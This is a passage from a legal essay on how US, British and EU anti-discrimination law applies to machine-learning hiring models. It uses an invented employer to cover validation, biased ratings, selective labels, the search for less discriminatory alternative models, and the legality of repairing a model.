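- Most of the jobs studied were near the top of their lines, although the company was using the tests to select people for entry-level work.
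- The employees studied were experienced and nearly all white, whereas the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

All four faults can recur in a model trained on supervisors' ratings. The second is the most serious, because such a model learns to reproduce whatever the supervisors had in mind. In *Albemarle*, the rankings were used only to check a test that someone else had written, whereas the invented employer used ratings both to train its model and to show that it works. If those ratings were prejudiced, the model would look better the more closely it copied the prejudice.

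### Three kinds of validation

Validation means gathering evidence that a selection method measures what it should. In *Albemarle*, the Court relied on federal guidelines from 1970. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which also contain the four-fifths rule, replaced them and recognise three kinds of this evidence.

Criterion-related evidence shows that scores are "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior", in the definition that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes. Content evidence shows that a test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct evidence shows that a method measures an identifiable trait that is important for doing the job well.

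A screening model will nearly always need criterion evidence. Content evidence might support a model that marks a programming exercise, but it is unavailable for one that uses job history, address and hobbies, because these are not samples of the applicant's work. Construct evidence requires the employer to name the trait being measured and show that it is important, which is impossible if the developers cannot say what the flagged component measures.

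eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the codified text, sets conditions for criterion-related evidence that deal with much of what went wrong at Albemarle. The employer should examine supervisors' ratings for signs of racial or sex bias, and keep people's test scores from influencing those ratings. The people studied should, as far as feasible, be representative of the people who apply. An employer can borrow another company's study, but only if the jobs involve substantially the same work. It cannot rely on the test's reputation or the vendor's marketing.

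The Guidelines also generally require the relationship between scores and performance to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This was hard for Albemarle to meet, with 105 employees split into ten groups. With 10,000 people, a correlation as small as 0.02 would pass, although a score that weak would be almost useless for choosing between two applicants. The Guidelines partly address this problem. They set no minimum correlation, but they provide for close review of a method that has a low correlation in a large study and a large adverse impact. For a model, this provision is a better safeguard than the significance test.

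Validation in this form is burdensome. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines treat as essential for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. Courts have not always required it. In 1988, four Supreme Court justices wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* that employers need not produce formal validation studies, even to defend standardised tests.

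### The plan to rescind the Guidelines

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines demand far more than Title VII does. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office would presume that selection methods are job-related, including aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, the kinds of requirement that Duke Power failed to justify.

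Such a presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related. Congress also stated in the 1991 Act that it was codifying the meaning of "job related" and "business necessity" in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. *Albemarle* was one of those decisions, but the opinion cites it only on alternatives and pretext. The opinion's best support is a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court said that housing defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interests their policies serve. The Court might now read Title VII in the same way.

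Each of the four agencies behind the Guidelines put them into its own regulations, so the text is being removed in stages. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed its references only through an interim rule, and it still requires federal employers to use job-related methods based on sound job analysis. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, a final rule that took effect on 26 October, lists the department's copy of the Guidelines among the regulations it covers.

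The EEOC's version matters most to private employers. The agency has split its rescission into two rules. One, planned for November, would withdraw the guidance on how to validate a test, and the agency did not intend to publish a proposal first. The other would end the duty to keep records of how selection methods affect different groups, and must go through public comment. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that the agency gave little reason for withdrawing the guidance, except that it predates the 1991 Act, and did not explain why the two rules were at different stages. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported in late June that the White House had just extended its approval of the record-keeping that the second rule would end.

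By early December, there was no sign that the EEOC had issued a final rule. If the agency issues one, employers will lose the official guidance on how to prove that a model is job-related. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) calls this the loss of a safe harbour, but notes that courts may still find the validation principles persuasive. In court, an employer that stopped validating its model because of the rescission might be able to rely only on the Office of Legal Counsel's presumption, which does not bind judges.

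### Whether prediction is enough

The invented employer has some evidence. Suppose supervisors would rate 55% of all 10,000 applicants as good, but 70% of those the model passes:

| | Applicants | Would be rated good | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3,400 | 2,380 | 70% |
| Rejected | 6,600 | 3,120 | 47% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,500 | 55% |

The correlation between passing and a good rating is about 0.22. That is modest, but far too large to be due to chance.

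In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst feared that evidence like this would nearly always be enough. Once a court accepts that the target is related to the job, a model that predicts the target is job-related too. Machine learning is designed to find correlations that predict a target, so any competently built model would be defensible. Barocas and Selbst thought the law would protect a model even if it worked by reproducing past prejudice or existing inequality, unless the claimant could show that its correlations were spurious.

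Even defenders of disparate impact law describe the test in terms of prediction. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), which explains the Justice Department's opinion to workers, gives the example of a job-related practice that "predicts who will perform well in the job". If a judge reads "perform well" as "get a good rating", the defence becomes as easy to establish as Barocas and Selbst feared.

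James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich replied in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), written as a judgment by an imaginary court. The court holds that when a model has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the model's scores explain job performance, not just that they correlate with it. An employer that cannot say why its model works loses the case. This rule is appealing because it makes the party that chose to use the model, and can pay to investigate it, bear the consequences of not understanding it.

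Pauline Kim, whose criticism of disparate impact doctrine began from the same problem, proposed that the employer should instead have to show that errors or bias in the data, or in how the developers built the model, are not distorting its results. This is more practical, because a company can check its records for missing groups and biased ratings without having to explain why a certain hobby predicts good work.

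Requiring an explanation also has a weakness, because people can invent a plausible story for almost any correlation. An employer could claim that a long commute shows a lack of commitment, or that team sports show an ability to cooperate, and a judge could not tell whether that was why the model used them. An explanation is useful only if the employer can test it. If the component is supposed to measure experience, it should correlate with other measures of experience. It should also predict good work among applicants within group B and within group W. If it predicts good ratings only when the groups are combined, it probably measures little beyond group membership.

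American courts have sometimes required more than a correlation. Philadelphia's transit authority made applicants for its police force run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far more women than men failed. It argued that fitter officers made more arrests. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the Third Circuit held that a discriminatory pass mark must measure the minimum needed to do the job successfully, so it was not enough to show that fitter officers were better. The authority later won with evidence of that minimum. Under this standard, the invented employer would have to defend its pass mark as well as its scores, but other federal appeals courts have been less strict.

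European law gives more grounds for demanding an explanation, because the respondent must prove that its practice is appropriate for the aim. In *Seymour-Smith*, the ECJ said that generalisations about what a measure might achieve are not enough to prove this. In *Danfoss*, it held that an employer could justify paying workers more for their training by showing that the training was important for their specific tasks.

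The ECJ has been more generous about length of service. In *Cadman* (2006), it held that employers do not normally have to justify paying more for it, unless a worker raises serious doubts about whether the criterion is appropriate in a particular job. The court accepted the criterion without statistics because experience generally helps people do their work better. *Cadman* does not prevent a court from accepting statistics in support of a learned proxy, but because the proxy comes without an explanation, the employer cannot expect the benefit of a presumption that rests on common experience.

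### How biased ratings weaken the evidence

The employer's figures depend on its supervisors' ratings. Suppose the supervisors would rate 65% of group W as good (3,900 people) and 40% of group B (1,600), which adds up to the 5,500 in the table. If 65% of each group would in fact do good work, the supervisors would be overlooking 1,000 good workers in group B.

If the model has learned to avoid the kind of people whom supervisors underrate, it will reject most of those 1,000. If it rejects all of them, the true share of good workers is still 70% among the applicants it passes, but 65% rather than 55% among all applicants. The model's advantage over choosing at random then falls from 15 percentage points to 5. The advantage would shrink less if the overlooked workers were spread more evenly, so the employer needs to know whom its supervisors overlook as well as how many.

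Common fairness tests would not reveal the problem. Suppose that 1,688 of the 2,400 people passed from group W would get good ratings, and 692 of the 1,000 from group B:

| Measure | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those passed who would be rated good | 70% | 69% |
| Share of those who would be rated good whom the model passes | 43% | 43% |
| Share of those who would do good work whom the model passes | 43% | 27% |

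The first two rows use the supervisors' ratings, and by both measures the model treats the groups almost identically. The third row uses the true quality of people's work in the extreme case, where a good worker from group W is much more likely to pass than a good worker from group B. Nothing in the employer's data would show this difference.

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) defines a fairness measure as bias-preserving if a model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Most of the 20 measures it reviews are bias-preserving. In this example, a perfect copy of the supervisors would pass 65% of group W and 40% of group B, yet still satisfy any test that only compares the model's errors between groups.

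They argue that EU law aims at real equality of opportunity and does not treat existing inequality as a neutral starting point. A deployer that relies on a bias-preserving measure should therefore have to justify that choice. Their argument is strongest when the labels are human judgments, as they are here, and weaker when the labels record an outcome that nobody had to judge. If a lender's records accurately show who repaid, a model that reproduces differences in repayment may preserve income inequality, but it also measures what the lender needs to know. The lender would have a good case that its model serves the aim, and the court would then have to weigh the harm to the group.

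An employer can check its ratings against evidence that depends less on supervisors' opinions, such as error rates or work samples marked by someone who doesn't know who did them. These measures can be unfair too. If managers give the best sales territories to people from group W, sales figures will reflect the managers' preferences.

### Outcomes nobody observed

The table also assumes that the employer knows how supervisors would have rated the people it rejected, which employers almost never know. Suppose the employer interviewed the 3,400 people who passed and hired 300 of them, and supervisors rated 210 as good. That gives the 70%, although it may be partly due to the interviews. The employer has no ratings for the 6,600 people the model rejected.

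The 55% for all applicants depends on the 47% for rejected applicants, which nobody has observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. If 70% of rejected applicants would also have earned good ratings, the model would add nothing. The employer could use the model to estimate how they would have done, but that would be using the model's predictions about these people to prove that those predictions were right.

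Data on past recruits do not solve the problem if recruiters chose them with the same care that the model is supposed to replace. Suppose recruiters hired people with employment gaps only if they had outstanding references. The records will show that people with gaps do well, and a model without access to the references will learn to favour gaps whatever the applicant's references. If recruiters demanded more of applicants from group B, the records will contain only the strongest of them, so they will provide little evidence about the rest.

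The most convincing remedy is to hire some applicants regardless of their scores. If the employer hired 200 people at random from those below the pass mark and supervisors rated 94 of them as good, it could estimate the missing figure at 47%, give or take about 7 points. That would be expensive, and some of those recruits would do badly. A cheaper approach is to have the model score applicants for a year without showing recruiters the scores, and then compare the scores with how the recruits performed. This still leaves out everyone the recruiters turned away, but the scores would not affect who was hired.

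### If the employer can explain neither the model nor the proxy

The 70% and 55% figures describe the whole model, so they do not show that the flagged component contributes anything. An American employer can still rely on these figures if the applicant challenged the model as a whole. The applicant will then have to challenge the component at a later stage by proposing a model without it.

She could try to make the employer defend the component sooner by citing *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The Supreme Court held there that a state agency could not excuse a discriminatory written exam by promoting enough Black candidates at the end of the process. But candidates had to pass that exam to go any further, whereas the component is one influence on a score, so a court could reasonably decide that it is not a separate barrier.

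In Europe and Britain, the employer has less to gain from defending the model as a whole. It has to prove that the disadvantage is necessary, and it can hardly do that if a third or more of the gap comes from a component whose purpose it cannot identify. In the invented case, fixing the component at its average reduced the gap from 15 points to 5, so a sensible tribunal would ask what the employer gained by letting the component add the other 10 points.

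An employer that can explain neither the model nor the component may still win if it has soundly validated the model, using ratings it has checked for bias and some evidence about the people it rejected. Many useful tests predicted performance before anyone understood why. Without such validation, the employer should lose in both the United States and Europe, because it bears the burden of proof and its only evidence is that the model's predictions match its supervisors' ratings. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's presumption, the same employer would probably win, since a model trained to predict job ratings is at least plausibly related to the job.

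## Searching for a less discriminatory model and weighing its cost

Suppose the employer has validated its model soundly, and the court accepts that the model helps it find good employees. The applicant can still point to the version her expert made by fixing the flagged component at its average. It passes 3,400 people, like the original, but 240 more of them are from group B, which raises the selection-rate ratio from 0.625 to 0.861. It also looks slightly less accurate, since supervisors would give good ratings to 2,363 of the people it passes (69.5%), compared with 2,380 (70%) under the original.

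This version may be what American lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same aim with a smaller disadvantage to the protected group. The applicant's chances depend on who has to find such an alternative and on whether a court counts 17 people out of 3,400 against it.

### Who has to find the alternative

Under Title VII, the claimant has to find the less discriminatory alternative, but American courts did not always put this burden on the claimant. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) trace the history in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), the Fourth Circuit held that an employer could prove business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Four years later, the Supreme Court remarked in *Albemarle* that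 even after an employer had proved its test was job-related, the employees could show that another test would serve its purpose with less racial impact. That remark became the third step of an American indirect discrimination claim.

When Congress wrote this step into Title VII in 1991, it did not define "alternative" but told courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court made alternatives harder to prove in *Wards Cove*. The law was unclear then too. Some courts have since required an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC, in its 2023 guidance, asked only for one that was "comparably effective". Courts also disagree about how much extra cost an employer has to accept.

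The claimant must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. In *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), police officers lost their challenge to a promotion exam because they could not show that the city had a chance to adopt their alternative before it made the promotions. A claimant whose expert builds a better model during the lawsuit could face the same objection.

In Britain the employer has to prove that its practice is proportionate. *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) explains what that involves. Mr Homer worked as a legal adviser for the police, who introduced a new career structure that required a law degree for the top grade. He was in his early sixties and could not have finished a part-time degree before he had to retire at 65.

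The UK Supreme Court held that the rule put people of his age at a particular disadvantage and sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether it was justified. Lady Hale explained that a rule can be an appropriate way to achieve an aim and still go further than is reasonably necessary. The tribunal had to compare the importance of the aim with the harm to the people affected and consider whether the employer could have achieved the aim in a less discriminatory way. It was not enough that a reasonable employer might have thought the rule justified.

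The word "reasonably" means that an employer does not have to prove that no other proposal was possible, as the Court of Appeal held in *Hardys & Hansons v Lax* (2005). The hypothetical employer would not have to rule out every possible model, but it would need a good reason for not using the one the expert has put before the tribunal.

The ECJ described a similar test in *CHEZ*, the case about the electricity meters. The Bulgarian court had to decide whether other measures would have prevented tampering equally well. If none would, it still had to decide whether the harm to the residents was out of proportion to the company's aim. Title VII has no equivalent of that last question, however badly the practice affects the group.

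### Why there is usually another model

Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose five men and five women apply for a loan, and three of the men and three of the women would repay it. A model that judges eight of the ten correctly is 80% accurate whichever two it gets wrong, and there are 45 possible pairs. A model that wrongly refuses two women accepts three men and one woman, while a model that wrongly refuses one man and one woman accepts two of each.

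A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model and may never learn that it exists. Black and colleagues argue that it therefore makes little sense to call a model necessary if its deployer could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. They want American courts to make the defendant show that it searched for such a model. The defendant has the data and the engineers, and developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so measuring each version's disparity adds little work.

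They would expect more effort where the disparity is larger. Some changes need no new data. For example, researchers using US tax records reduced disparities in audits by training models to predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud.

The main objection to shifting the burden of proof is that nobody should have to prove a negative. The US housing department gave this reason in 2013 when it left the burden with claimants. A duty to search for a less discriminatory model largely avoids the problem, because the employer has to prove only what it did. In Europe and Britain, an employer that never searched will already struggle to prove that its own model was necessary.

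Many American lenders already search for less discriminatory models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance, though lenders differed widely in how they looked for alternatives.

Even a proper search may not settle whether a less discriminatory model is accurate enough to adopt. The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It then tried different combinations of inputs and training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller disparities. It accepted an alternative as accurate enough if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty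 around the original model's performance. Upstart replied that this approach would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and declined to adopt it. The work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, offer a more exact search, restricted to linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Their program either finds a less discriminatory alternative or certifies that no linear model qualifies as one. To qualify, a model must not refuse a larger share of the people who would repay, or accept a larger share of those who would default, because both mistakes cost the lender money. The certificate covers only linear models, so a lender that uses a neural network could not rely on it to show that no alternative exists.

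The result of the search also depends on how disparity is measured. Gillis and colleagues suggest one measure, the difference between groups in how often a lending model refuses people who would repay. By the equivalent measure for hiring, the invented model has no disparity to reduce, because it passes 43% of the people in each group whom supervisors would rate as good. The applicant should therefore insist on a search that compares overall pass rates.

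### The limits of a search

An employer might argue that if supervisors would rate 65% of group W as good and only 40% of group B, any accurate model must pass group W more often. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that this is true only of extremely accurate models. They measure a model's usefulness, *U*, as the share of good candidates it passes minus λ times the share of other candidates it passes, where λ reflects how costly the second kind of pass is. A rule with equal pass rates and at least the same usefulness exists whenever *U* is no higher than:

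*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower shares of good candidates, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are those shares, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and other candidates. With λ set at 1, the limit for the invented applicants is 1 − (4,000/4,500) × 0.25, or about 0.78. The employer's model scores about 0.21, because it passes 43% of the good candidates and 23% of the others.

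The theorem holds because an employer that could predict every rating could pass 34% of each group and choose only people who would be rated good, since both groups have more than enough of them. It refutes the argument that equal pass rates are impossible without a loss. But it does not show that the employer could have built a fairer model, because no real model can predict every rating.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. This is a weak excuse for not searching, because they also show that a developer with full information about the applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the best one.

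It is harder for claimants to prove that a proposed alternative works. Someone who already has the data can write a rule that stores the right answer for every past recruit and passes the same share of each group among recent applicants. The rule would look perfect on both sets of people but be useless for future applicants. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they kept back during training, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how one can reasonably expect it to perform in future. A court would have to be suspicious of a claimant's model that was much more complicated than the employer's.

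A claimant may also have information that the employer lacked when it chose its model. Suppose two versions looked identical in development, the employer picked one at random, and the other would have had a smaller gap among the people who then applied. Laufer and colleagues think it unreasonable to fault the employer for its choice, though later data may be a good reason to switch. But indirect discrimination law does not require fault, and the employer's excuse weakens if it keeps the same model after seeing the results.

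They then tested a simple search by training 10,000 versions of several kinds of model, varying the random starting point or resampling the training data. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, and measured it on another. On US census data, this reduced the gap by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1 for random forests, compared with the average version. The random forests also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less useful. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

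Fixing the component in the invented model reduces the gap by 10 points. The two results are not directly comparable, but random retraining seems unlikely to remove a strong proxy. If reconstructing group membership helps a model fit the training data, most versions will probably learn to do it.

The experiment also casts doubt on using a company's rejection of a less discriminatory model as evidence against the company, as Black and colleagues suggest a claimant could. Among the random forests in the census test, the version that looked best in the search was also best on new people only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a version that would have done better. It should record why it rejected each version, and a court should read those records in light of what the company could have known.

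### Estimating an alternative from outside

A claimant may have no access to the model and no money to train a comparable one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for her to show that a less discriminatory model exists without building it. She needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate sizes of the model and its full training set. The defendant would have to supply most of this, but not the model itself.

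The claimant trains small models, each with a different penalty for treating the groups unequally. She plots every model's prediction error against its gap between the groups, and traces the lowest error found for each size of gap. She then fits a formula to that curve and uses it to predict where the curve would lie for a model as large as the defendant's. In simplified form, the formula is:

lowest error = *c* + *k*/*N*^α + *k*/*D*^β + *h*(gap)

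*N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and *h* is a curve with its own three constants. More data or a larger model lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. If the defendant's model has a much larger gap than the curve predicts for the same error, a less discriminatory model probably exists.

The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit it. Their own experiments used many more, with three runs at each of 100 penalty settings, on artificial data for 10,000 people. The formula closely matched the best results for models of different sizes, but several sets of constants fitted the same results well. This is a problem for a claimant, because curves that fit small models similarly can predict different results for large ones.

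Their proof also assumes that the model receives group membership as an input, and that the other inputs carry no information about it. A learned proxy arises in the opposite case, where the model isn't given group membership but other inputs carry information about it. The experiments are more encouraging, because the formula still fitted when two of the 20 inputs together determined each person's group. But nobody should rely on the formula to win a case about a real hiring model until someone has tested it on real data.

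Under Title VII, a claimant must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, and an employer can hardly refuse a model that nobody has built. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that courts may not accept such an estimate as proof, but suggest that it could help persuade a judge to give the claimant access to the model and its data. That seems its most realistic use in the United States. In Europe, where the employer has to prove necessity, a credible estimate could be more directly useful.

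### Ways to repair the model

An employer that has found a proxy can change the model in several ways. All the methods below need data on group membership during development, but none needs it when the model scores a new applicant:

| Method | What the developer needs group data for | What the model needs to score someone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping features | Deciding which inputs to remove | The remaining inputs | Other inputs can replace the proxy |
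| Searching over training runs | Comparing finished models | The usual inputs | Gains depend on luck and may be small |
| Penalising group differences or predictions in training | Calculating the penalty | The usual inputs | The model may favour other traits typical of the group |
| Adjusting a feature | Training the adjuster | The usual inputs, with one of them adjusted first | It treats one feature at a time |
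| Fixing a component | Finding and testing the component | The usual inputs, and a change inside the model | It may remove useful information |

Dropping features is the simplest method and works well when one input causes most of the harm. It is much less effective against a combination of inputs, like the five weak clues in the earlier example. If the employer removes one clue and retrains the model, the other four remain, and the model may give them more weight.

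A penalty acts on the whole model. In the version that Cen and colleagues use, training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the gap between the groups' average scores. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary model, and raising it narrows the gap, usually with some loss of accuracy. A related method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first whenever the second succeeds. The lender Upstart presents this as its way of finding less discriminatory alternatives in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, a page on its website.

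Nirek Sharma, whose test for proxy capacity the expert used earlier, also proposes a way to keep a flagged feature without keeping all that it reveals. The idea resembles trimming the length of someone's credit history, so that a very long one no longer gives away their age but the figure still helps predict repayment. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* generalises this with an adjuster, *g*, that calculates a correction for each person from their other inputs:

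adjusted feature = original feature + *g*(other inputs)

The developer trains *g* to make the adjusted feature less revealing, while a penalty keeps the corrections small. The main model then receives only the adjusted feature and the other inputs.

Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Low educational attainment was a weak proxy for membership of the census category "some other race". In the region where the proxy was strongest, 29% of people belonged to that category, compared with about 12% in the full dataset. One adjuster lowered the 29% share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the predictive benefit of including education. Adding random noise to the education feature instead had lowered the share only to about 20% by the time the predictive benefit disappeared.

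Like Sharma's test, the adjuster treats one feature at a time, so it would have little effect on the separate inputs behind the invented component. The employer could try adjusting the component's value instead, but Sharma has not tested that.

Another remedy employers sometimes propose is to let people decide the cases the model is unsure about. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that this can create a new disadvantage. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so applicants from those groups would wait longer and depend more on one staff member's judgment. Sargeant and colleagues think an employer or lender could more easily justify showing staff every prediction and marking the uncertain ones. Someone can also challenge the remedy itself as a practice, so the employer should test its effect on every group,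 including those the original model did not harm.

### Whether 17 people are a measurable loss

The employer will say that the expert's version is worse at finding good employees. If the employer hires 300 of the 3,400 people who pass, and the proportions stay the same, about 210 of those recruits would earn good ratings under the original model and 208 or 209 under the expert's version.

The two versions agree about most applicants, so the comparison depends on the people whose result changes. At least 264 people lose their pass, all from group W, and at least 264 gain one: 240 from group B and the 24 from group W in the component's highest region. If about 55% of the people in each of these two sets would earn good ratings, the standard error of the difference is:

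√(2 × 264 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 11.4

The 95% range around the loss of 17 therefore runs from a gain of about 5 to a loss of about 39. If more people changed places, the range would be wider. Even with a rating for every applicant, the employer could not be confident that the original model would do better next time.

In reality the employer has ratings only for the people it hires. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 69.5%, it would need ratings for about 130,000 recruits from each version. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a formal test for whether an alternative exists, using limited data in which some outcomes are missing. The test assumes there is no alternative and looks for evidence against that assumption. That suits an American case, where the claimant has the burden of proof. In Europe, an employer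 that used the test and found no such evidence would not have proved that its model was necessary.

The ratings may also be biased. The apparent loss would be a gain if supervisors overlooked at least 18 good workers among the extra 240 people from group B and none among those who lost their pass.

An American court that demanded strict equality could still reject the expert's version. It fails the conditions that Gillis and colleagues set, because it passes 43.0% of the people who would be rated good, down from 43.3%, and 23.0% of the others, up from 22.7%. *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, a short summary by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun of their work, leaves open whether an alternative may be somewhat less accurate. Two models almost never perform identically, so a rule requiring strict equality would let an employer defeat nearly any alternative by pointing to a difference nobody would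 notice.

The opposite mistake would be to accept any alternative whose loss is not statistically significant. With only 50 recruits to compare, a much worse model could pass that test. The monitor's approach at Upstart has a similar weakness, because the less precisely a company measures performance, the more alternatives fall within the range of uncertainty. The court would do better to decide first how large a loss would matter to the business, and then ask whether the evidence rules out a loss that large. If a loss of 2 percentage points would matter, the expert's version is good enough, since even 39 people are only 1.1% of those who pass. But this conclusion relies on the invented ratings for all 10,000 applicants, and a real claimant would have to estimate many of them.

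A British tribunal would probably find against the employer. It would weigh a loss that may not exist against 240 more people from group B passing, and the uncertainty would count against the employer because the employer has to prove that its model is proportionate. An EU court would probably reach the same result, either because the two versions are about equally effective or because the harm is out of proportion to such a small benefit.

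The American and British tests would differ more if the alternative were clearly worse at selecting good candidates. Suppose it passed 170 fewer good candidates instead of 17. The share rated good would fall to 65%, and the model would lose a third of its 15-point advantage over choosing at random. An American claimant would probably lose, because the alternative would be neither equally nor comparably effective. A British tribunal would have to weigh the loss of accuracy against the harm, and might accept that loss for an office job but not for a job where a poor recruit could endanger people.

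The expert's version satisfies the four-fifths rule but still leaves a 5-point gap, which an employer that adopts it will have to justify if another applicant sues.

### Whether the repair is itself discrimination

People from group W who passed under the old model but fail under the new one could also sue. They would argue that the employer discriminated against them by changing its model to help another group.

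US law forbids the most obvious repair, which is to give each group its own pass mark. Section 2000e-2(l), which Congress also added in 1991, bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different pass marks or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to public employment agencies that had ranked people on an aptitude test only against others of the same race. If the invented model counts as a test, which seems likely, the employer cannot use a separate pass mark for group B to pass 34% of each group.

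Fixing the component is different because the employer makes the same change for every applicant. The 120 people from group W in the highest region benefit from it, as do the 880 from group B. Nobody's score depends on their group, so the section probably does not forbid the change. A challenger would reply that the employer looked at group membership to decide what to change.

Penalties and adjusters are riskier, because a model trained to close a gap may do so by rewarding traits that are common in the disadvantaged group. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley showed this in 2018 with an artificial hiring example in which hair length was irrelevant to the work. A model trained to select men and women more equally, without being told anyone's sex, learned to favour long hair as a proxy for being a woman. This helped men with long hair and hurt women with short hair.

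Black and colleagues, who argued for the duty to search, accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. They think it is safer to choose the less discriminatory of two finished models, because the developer is not deciding anyone's application by race. Some critics object even to this choice on constitutional grounds.

An employer's legal risk also depends on when it changes its model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The US Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city did not have a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. The invented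 employer should therefore repair its model before the next round of hiring. If it withdrew passes from people it had already told, it would risk a claim like the firefighters'.

European law seems more favourable to correcting a model, judging from one of the few decisions on the subject. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. Its algorithm chooses them using profile texts and previous likes, and does not receive users' photographs or ethnicity. Some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity. Breeze suspected that people tended to like others of their own ethnicity and that, because most users were white, the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct this.

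In September 2023 the Institute replied that Breeze was not only allowed but required to correct its algorithm. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Institute found the algorithm indirectly discriminatory. Users are allowed to have ethnic preferences when choosing a date, but a company that provides a service may not reproduce the effect of those preferences without justification. The Institute also held that correcting the algorithm would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

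The decision has less force than the word "must" suggests. It is advisory, like the Institute's opinion on Facebook, and the Institute accepted Breeze's account of how the algorithm behaved without statistics to support it. Breeze did not try to justify the disadvantage, so the Institute did not consider whether it was justified. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have succeeded if it had tried. Matching people is probably a legitimate aim, and the hardest question would have been whether another workable algorithm could match people with less harm. They suggest Breeze might have had to show that it had looked for one as well as it could.

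The ECJ might also treat such a repair as positive discrimination. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss work by Hilde Weerts and other scholars, who expect that under existing case law courts would treat many technical corrections like quotas. The ECJ has allowed employers to prefer women only in narrow circumstances, such as when candidates are equally qualified, and only if a man can still be chosen on other grounds. British law has a similar rule for recruitment. Weerts and colleagues argue that courts should not apply these limits to a correction that removes a bias already in the system.

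That argument applies when the hypothetical employer fixes the component, which accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gap between the groups. The argument would be much harder to make if the employer then added points to group B's scores to close the remaining 5-point gap, because nobody has shown that those 5 points come from a bias in the model.

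## Who can enforce the law, and what stops them

The rejected applicant needs a lawyer, an expert and the employer's records before a court can apply any of these tests to the model. A public agency can pay for the lawyer and the expert, and can often demand the records. American federal agencies used to do this in disparate impact cases, but by late 2026 they had largely stopped. European agencies are gaining powers, although many can still only recommend that a company change its model.

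### How the US federal agencies withdrew

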